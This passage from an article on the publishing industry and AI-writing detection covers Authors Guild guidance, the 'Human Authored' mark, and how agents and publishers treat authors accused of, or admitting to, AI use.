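In spring 2026, the Authors Guild told publishers never to cancel a contract or withdraw a book solely because of accusations or detector results, which it said would be a material breach of contract. It also asked them to disclose their methods, track their tools' accuracy, and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. In October, it published *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, guidance on using detectors and handling undisclosed AI use. In it, the Guild acknowledges that many authors fear being falsely accused, and asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

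The advice would have helped Ballard more than Mertens or Falade, because Hachette had a contract with Ballard that it could breach. Mertens and Falade lost their agents' support first, and an agent who withdraws a manuscript doesn't have to prove that the author broke a publishing contract. Agents also need editors to trust the books they offer, so they have a reason to drop a suspected author quickly.

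The Guild offers a "Human Authored" mark that writers can put on their books after signing a statement that a person wrote them. To Vima reports that critics object to the mark's reliance on the honour system, which can't stop someone who is willing to lie. The mark might reassure a reader choosing between two novels, but it wouldn't have helped the accused authors, who had already denied using AI. In *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026), Orna Ross, who directs the Alliance of Independent Authors, discusses due process for accused authors and argues that certifying writing as human-made isn't what matters most.

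Being honest about AI use can also hurt writers. The agent Emma Dries told To Vima that she had turned down a nonfiction writer whose work excited her after the writer admitted using AI often, supposedly only for inspiration. Dries expected the writer, who already had other offers, to get published without the subject coming up again. Coral Hart, a romance author who publishes AI-written novels under many names, advises authors who use AI not to disclose it. As long as agents reject people for admitting even minor use, authors who follow the Guild's request for transparency take a risk that dishonest competitors avoid.

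Friedman (2026), in *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, expects the public scandals to end fairly soon, arguing that those of 2026 came from books that publishers had acquired before detectors were widely used. Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses detection, but not everyone in the trade does. McKean (2026), a literary agent, answers the title question of the post *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* with "We have so many better things to do." But if more publishers check manuscripts before making an offer, they will have fewer books to withdraw. A wrongly flagged author would then get an ordinary rejection, with no accusation to answer and no way of knowing that a detector had played a part.
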